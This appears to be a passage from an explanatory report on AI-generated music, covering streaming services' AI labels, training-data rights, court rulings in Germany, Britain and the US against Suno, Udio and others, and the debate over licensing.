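Even a good detector makes many mistakes on a large service. Suppose 90,000 new tracks arrive, 30,000 of them generated, and the detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the human-made ones. It misses 1,500 generated tracks and wrongly flags 600 human-made ones. If compression and editing cut the detection rate to 70%, it misses 9,000 generated tracks. Since 14 October 2026, YouTube Music has labeled songs using its own detection tools and information from music companies. Digital Trends' *YouTube Music is making AI-generated songs easier to spot while listening*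 notes that YouTube's announcement gave no accuracy figure, so artists can't tell how often it mislabels human work.

### Apple Music's "Made With AI" labels

Apple Music relies on the companies that deliver the music to declare AI use. It introduced optional Transparency Tags in March 2026. On 20 August it told labels, distributors and other providers that they must use the tags whenever AI created "a material portion" of the content, according to *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026). The rule covers recordings, compositions, artwork and music videos.

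A song made mainly by a generator clearly counts as material use. Smaller contributions are harder to judge because the reported rule gives no percentage. A generated bass line might be material in a disco track but trivial in an orchestral one. If Apple added a bass generator to Logic Pro, many producers would face this question, and Logic Pro could help by recording in the project file which stems a model made.

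The tags were originally for Apple's use, and listeners couldn't see them. In the August email, quoted in *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content* (Mendes, 2026), Apple said it would show them to users as "Made With AI" labels "later this year". As of early December 2026, no report appears to have confirmed that Apple has added the labels.

The system depends on honest declarations from providers, so a missing label will not prove that people made a song. If listeners avoid labelled songs, some providers have a reason not to declare theirs. According to Alston, Apple says that fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening.

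A label also doesn't show what a model was trained on. A song would carry the same label whether the model was trained entirely on licensed music or without permission, and the label wouldn't identify the recordings behind the song or show whether their owners had been paid. The provider often couldn't supply that information, because a distributor can truthfully declare that a song came from Suno without knowing what Suno trained on. Apple would know what its own generator had trained on, and could publish a list of the catalogues alongside the model.

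## What may a company train on, and who must agree?

A company that wants to train on a commercial song may need permission from several people, because one song contains several separate rights.

### The rights in one song

The composition is the melody, the harmony and the words. Its writers own it at first, and they usually sign it over to a music publisher or let a collecting society license it for them. The recording is one performance of the composition, and it usually belongs to a record company. A cover version is a new recording of the same composition, so it has a different owner. Some places also give performers rights, separate from copyright, over their voice and likeness.

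Suno faces claims over recordings, compositions and voices. Universal and Sony are suing it over recordings. In November 2026 the music publisher Eight Mile Style sued it over compositions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elvis rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue Suno, testing the ELVIS Act* (2026). The publisher controls 269 compositions, including Eminem's "Lose Yourself", but Eminem is not a party. On the same day, a group of Elvis Presley's rights holders sued Suno over his voice and his copyrights. They rely on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against using an artist's voice commercially without permission. Suno denies the claims by Eight Mile Style and the Presley group, and says it blocks prompts that name artists or songs.

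In the United States, the copyright in a recording protects against copying the actual sounds but not against imitating them. A model could therefore produce a convincing imitation of a record that doesn't infringe the record company's copyright in the recording, though it might still infringe the copyright in the composition or violate a law protecting voices. This is one reason the record companies concentrate on the copies Suno and Udio made for training.

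A single composition can also have several owners. The Munich Regional Court (2026) faced this issue when GEMA, the German collecting society, sued Suno over six songs. "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan" each have three writers, and one of the three never signed GEMA's agreement on AI. The other two authorised GEMA to seek an injunction without him. For "Rasputin", the son of a deceased co-writer signed in his father's place.

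### Why a streaming licence may not cover training

A streaming contract allows a service to store recordings and deliver them to listeners. To train a model, a company makes further copies for a different purpose as it assembles a dataset, converts the recordings into latents or tokens, and often backs them up. Whether a contract permits those copies depends on its wording, and Apple's contracts with record companies are not public. Those contracts also wouldn't necessarily bind the publishers, who license the compositions separately.

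GEMA's contracts suggest that older agreements can leave doubt about AI rights. GEMA already managed its members' rights, but to avoid legal uncertainty, it signed supplementary agreements with the writers and publishers of the disputed songs between September 2024 and October 2025. These stated that GEMA's rights included training AI systems and the output of those systems.

Apple does not appear to have disclosed any music training data, or any licence to train on music, for the work RuntimeWire reported. That is only weak evidence that it has no licence, since a company has little reason to announce one before it announces a product.

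### The United Kingdom

British copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which means using a computer to analyse works in bulk. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for this purpose, but only for non-commercial research. A university laboratory could rely on the exception, but an Apple researcher developing a feature for Logic Pro almost certainly couldn't, even if the work also led to a published paper.

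In December 2024 the British government proposed a much broader exception, which would have let companies train on any work unless its owner had opted out. Many musicians objected that they would have to police the use of their songs. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it no longer had a preferred option and wanted more evidence before changing the law. No new exception appears to have followed, so a company that copies songs in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence.

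The London vacancy doesn't settle whether that rule would apply to Apple's model, because Apple may keep its training data elsewhere. Copyright is territorial, so British law covers copying that takes place in Britain. A researcher in London can start a training run on computers abroad, using recordings that never pass through Britain. If the team also copied songs onto machines in London for experiments, British law would apply to those copies.

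Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over an image generator. Part of its claim failed because the training had taken place abroad, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The High Court also ruled in November 2025 that the trained model was not itself an infringing copy, because it didn't store Getty's pictures. A court in Munich has since reached the opposite conclusion in a case about music.

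### Germany

Germany's exception for text and data mining is broader than Britain's. It covers commercial use unless the owner has reserved the rights, which GEMA did on its website. The Munich Regional Court has ruled in two cases that the exception did not protect an AI developer.

The first case, in November 2025, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court held OpenAI responsible for the copying, not the users who typed simple prompts. OpenAI has appealed, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*.

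The second judgment, on 31 July 2026, concerned the music itself. The court found that Suno had copied the songs from YouTube by bypassing a technical measure against downloading. To test the model, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, such as "Disco, late 70s" for "Rasputin". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The court concluded that the outputs contained recognisable versions of the songs, so the model must have memorised them. It also concluded that storing the model on servers in Germany was itself copying.

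GEMA entered the same prompt 4 times for "Mambo No. 5", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and chose the clearest result for each song. This exaggerates how often an ordinary user would get a copy. It does less to undermine the finding of memorisation, because a model that had not learned a tune would be very unlikely to produce a close version of it even in 176 attempts. According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the court took the repetition into account when it rejected the argument that Suno had made the songs available at a time of the user's choosing. It still found that Suno had infringed another right of communication to the public.

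The reasoning about storage could matter a great deal to Apple because an on-device model would be on every German customer's iPhone or Mac, whereas Suno's model was on servers in Germany. If Apple's model had memorised protected songs, a court that followed the Munich judgment could treat each installation as a copy. The London court's reasoning in Getty's case would support the opposite conclusion. Apple would therefore have a legal as well as an artistic reason to test for memorisation before releasing a model.

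The court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States. German law lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer before the same court, and European rules required that court to apply American law to copying in America. Suno argued that its training was fair use, the main American exception to copyright. The judges decided all four fair use factors against Suno, giving particular weight to the similarity between the outputs and the songs and to how Suno had obtained the recordings.

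This part of the judgment has limited reach. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* points out that only collecting societies can use this route. American courts also don't have to follow a German court's reading of American law. The judgment is not final. Suno said the court had misunderstood its technology and American law, and that it was considering an appeal. The court ordered Suno to stop using the songs, disclose its related revenue and pay damages, which have not yet been set. GEMA can enforce each of the main prohibitions before an appeal ends if it provides security of €150,000.

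A developer that had bought its recordings and whose model didn't reproduce them would have a much better defence than Suno had. It still couldn't be sure of winning, because GEMA argues that commercial training needs a licence whatever the model produces.

### The United States

American judges decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In AI cases they have concentrated on whether training is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose, and whether it harms the market for the original.

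The rulings so far point in different directions, and none of them concerns a music generator. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) describes the main ones:

| Case | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Books | Training was fair use, but the judge did not excuse copies downloaded from pirate sites |
| Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025 | Books by 13 authors | Meta won on training because the authors offered no meaningful evidence of market harm |
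| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, September 2026 | 2,243 summaries of points of law | Training was not fair use |

Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. The case suggests that the source of a recording can matter even when the training itself is lawful. Getting its files from record companies would therefore help Apple, but it would still have to show that it was allowed to train on them.

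The ROSS decision has more authority because it comes from an appeals court. But ROSS's product was a search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters and couldn't write new text, which the judges mentioned as a difference from generative AI. The decision also doesn't bind the courts in Massachusetts and New York, where the record companies are suing Suno and Udio.

A closer comparison is a California case in which Universal and other publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence* reported that the judge questioned both sides at a hearing on 21 October but did not rule. But that case is about a general chatbot, and a music generator's output competes more directly with its training material, which makes it harder for the developer to defend against a claim of market harm.

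### Suno and Udio in court

Universal, Sony and Warner sued both companies in June 2024. Some of these disputes have since ended in settlements, and new ones have begun:

| Dispute | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Universal and Sony against Suno, about 560 recordings | Unproven claim; decision on fair use pending |
| Universal and Sony against Suno, 60,202 more recordings | Unproven claim; Suno has asked the court to pause the case |
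| Sony against Udio, two cases | Unproven claims |
| Universal against Udio | Settled in October 2025, with a licence |
| Warner against Udio and Suno | Settled in November 2025, with licences |
| GEMA against Suno | Ruling largely for GEMA, not final |
| Presley's rights holders and Eight Mile Style against Suno | Unproven claims, filed in November 2026 |

A settlement shows that both sides preferred an agreement to the risk of losing. It doesn't establish that the training was illegal, and it doesn't bind anyone else.

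The judge in the first case would not let the Universal and Sony labels add the 60,202 recordings, so they filed a parallel suit in September, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge ruled on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). No fair use ruling appears to have followed by the end of November.

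The number of recordings matters because American law allows fixed damages for each work, normally $750 to $30,000 and up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. If all 60,202 recordings qualified separately, the total would be at least $45 million and could reach $9 billion. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026, so even a moderate chance of losing gives it a strong reason to settle.

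In the second case, Universal and Sony also object to the training data for version 6 of Suno's model, which was released in September. A Suno executive said the data included licensed music from Warner and "user data". Universal and Sony argue that the user data consists of earlier models' outputs and users' preferences between them, so it exists only because Suno copied their recordings. MusicRadar's *Suno's v6 is not a fresh start* quotes them calling the new model "the fruit of the same poisoned tree".

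If a court accepted that argument, a developer could not remove a legal problem just by replacing the original recordings. Preference alignment and distillation both use material from an earlier model, so the developer would need to know how that model was trained. Apple would face the same issue if it tuned its own generator on clips made by someone else's model. But preferences are very different from the sound of any particular recording, and the record companies may find it hard to show that using them copies anything.

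### What Universal and Warner have licensed

Universal has licensed music to Udio, and Warner has licensed music to both Udio and Suno. Suno's version 6 is its first model built with licensed music, which comes from Warner, BMG and Believe. Constantin (2026) reported in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno also agreed in its settlement with Warner to retire its earlier models. The companies have not published a list of the recordings.

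The agreements promise artists a choice, but it is unclear how much they can refuse. An artist might object to training, to a feature that uses their name or voice, or both. When Warner announced its agreement with Suno in 2025, it promised artists control over the use of their names, voices and compositions in generated songs. Suno's features built around individual artists will be opt-in, but the company was still developing them in September, according to CNA's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*.

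The Los Angeles Times' *Why some musicians aren’t happy about labels signing AI deals with platforms* (2026) reports that none of the companies has disclosed how many artists have agreed or what they will earn. It also notes that an artist's contract with a record company may limit the artist's choice. A company that owns the recordings outright may be able to license them for training without asking the artist.

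Session musicians have even less influence. In June the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed recordings its members played on without paying the musicians or identifying the recordings. The union relies on a clause in its labour agreement that requires payment when a record company puts a recording to a new use. The companies have asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the union has no agreement with them about AI. The union's lawyer acknowledged this in court. That admission is awkward for the union, but the clause would achieve little if it covered only uses that both sides had already negotiated.

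Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that a licence between companies doesn't by itself show that musicians consented or were paid fairly. Apple would need more than the record companies' agreement if it wanted artists to trust its model.

The agreements also restrict what users can do with their songs. After settling with Universal, Udio stopped letting users download their songs and planned a service in which the music would stay on its platform. In August 2026 it adopted technology intended to prevent users from distributing songs elsewhere, according to Music IP Holdings (2026), which owns the patents on it. The terms Suno announced with Warner are less restrictive. Free users can play and share their songs, while paying users can download a limited number each month.

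Udio's arrangement wouldn't work in Logic Pro, because producers have to export their finished tracks and release them. Universal might accept a closed service more readily, since songs made there can't compete with its artists on Spotify or Apple Music. In September it announced another licence for a platform where fans can remix songs, with the audio company ElevenLabs. Universal Music Group (2026) said the platform would use tracks from participating artists. Apple could do the same for a remixing feature in Apple Music, but a tool for producers would need broader rights.

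Apple could also commission its own recordings, paying composers and session players to make thousands of bass and drum parts under contracts that cover training and the commercial use of outputs. It would then need no permission from record companies or publishers, provided the musicians played original material. The cost would rise quickly if the model had to cover many styles, and Apple would probably still need existing catalogues for complete songs with vocals.

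### The voice claims against Apple

In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed a proposed class action against Apple in Chicago, alleging that it used their recordings to train voice models without asking. They filed eight similar suits against Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung, Adobe and ElevenLabs. The plaintiffs include the broadcasters Carol Marin and Phil Rogers, the podcasters Robin Amer, Yohance Lacour and Alison Flowers, and the narrators Lindsay Dorcus and Victoria Nassif, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawsuits accuse tech giants of "stealing" voices of well-known journalists*.

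The plaintiffs sue mainly under Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act, not copyright law. The act requires a company to get written consent before it collects a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint or a voiceprint. Damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The plaintiffs also make claims under publicity and consumer protection laws.

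Apple's lawyers reply that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet" and give no facts suggesting that Apple trained on them. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) reported this response in August, when the nine cases were before seven judges and Apple had asked for one judge to hear them all. The claims were then at an early stage and unproven.

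Apple's objection is serious, because a recording's presence online doesn't show who used it. But the plaintiffs can hardly know what Apple trained on unless Apple discloses it or a court orders it to. Apple's researchers have described the training data for some of its voice systems, including internal recordings for Siri's new voices. These descriptions are some evidence in Apple's favour, though they don't cover every voice model Apple has built.

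The plaintiffs would have to show both that Apple used their recordings and that it extracted voiceprints from them. In the related case against Google, they argue that the voiceprints are now part of the model's parameters and reappear in the speech it generates, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. A model that has learned how thousands of people pronounce a vowel may not be able to identify any of them. A vector calculated from a reference recording to imitate one speaker is much closer to a voiceprint, because it describes that particular voice. A California judge considered a similar question in a separate case against Meta, and let the case continue because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained recordings in a way that could identify the speaker, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint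 Privacy Claims*.

Apple is also defending an older case about voiceprints in Siri. The plaintiffs allege that Siri learns to recognise its users' voices without the written consent that the same Illinois law requires. In January 2026 a judge allowed the case to proceed on behalf of up to 3 million people, according to Legal Newsline's *Siri class action lawsuit greenlit, billions at stake*. At one violation per person, damages could be $3 billion to $15 billion. The case concerns recognising voices rather than generating them, but it shows how much a company could owe for failing to get written consent.

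Apple could face both copyright and voice claims over a singing model. If it trained the model on released songs, a record company's licence might cover the recordings but not the singers' voices. Suno's critics argue that blocking artists' names doesn't protect them enough. Eight Mile Style alleges that users can get a track in Eminem's style without naming him, by asking for "aggressive rap, rapid-fire flow, dark humor". A safer design would offer only the voices of singers who had agreed, and wouldn't let users upload a recording of somebody else to imitate.

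### The arguments over permission

GEMA and other artists' groups argue that developers earn money from models that would be worthless without human music, so musicians should be able to refuse the use of their work or be paid for it. They can point to Suno, which had more than 2 million paying subscribers by February 2026 and was on course for $300 million in annual revenue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*.

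The best reply is that copyright protects particular works, not the general knowledge a listener can take from them. Bass players learn from other people's records without owing royalties to the owners of those records. Suno is using part of this argument against a group of musicians led by Jason Isbell, who accuse it of exploiting their identifying attributes. Adlin (2026) reported in *AI Co. Suno Seeks Toss Of Musicians' Claims It Copies Styles* that Suno wants the case dismissed on the grounds that American copyright law doesn't protect an artist's style.

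The comparison with human learning is persuasive about outputs that merely share a style, but it doesn't settle the argument about training. A developer copies millions of complete recordings, which a bass player doesn't do by listening to a record. A court still has to decide whether the comparison is a good enough reason to excuse those copies.

Artists also fear competition. In the case over lyrics, the publishers' lawyer said that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months, and that such models could easily flood the market. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the publishers couldn't identify a specific instance of harm. Many of the people asking for lyrics would never have paid a songwriter, so a request is not necessarily a lost sale. Apple's own figures show that fully generated music still gets only a tiny share of listening on Apple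 Music, which also suggests limited harm so far. But those figures are weak evidence about music for adverts, games and videos, where buyers may care less about who made it and where session musicians and composers earn part of their living.

Developers can also argue on practical grounds that if every recording required permission, only the richest companies could build music models. A large model may need millions of recordings, each with several owners, and a small company could never negotiate with all of them. Artists can reply that licensed models already exist. Adobe sells one, Suno has moved to one, and Tal and colleagues trained theirs on licensed music. The concern about small companies is still reasonable, but collecting societies could reduce the problem by offering one licence for many compositions, as they already do for radio.

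These licences have become a legal argument. In the ROSS case, the appeals court counted harm to a developing market for training licences against the developer. Developers object that this is circular, because an owner loses a licence fee only if the law required a licence, and the judge in Meta's case agreed. The objection is logically strong, but it becomes harder to press as more companies pay for licences, because a judge can see that a working market exists.

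Apple would find the practical argument especially hard to make, because it can afford licences. Even if American courts eventually decided that training on music without permission was fair use, Apple would still have a strong commercial reason to ask, because it depends on the record companies.
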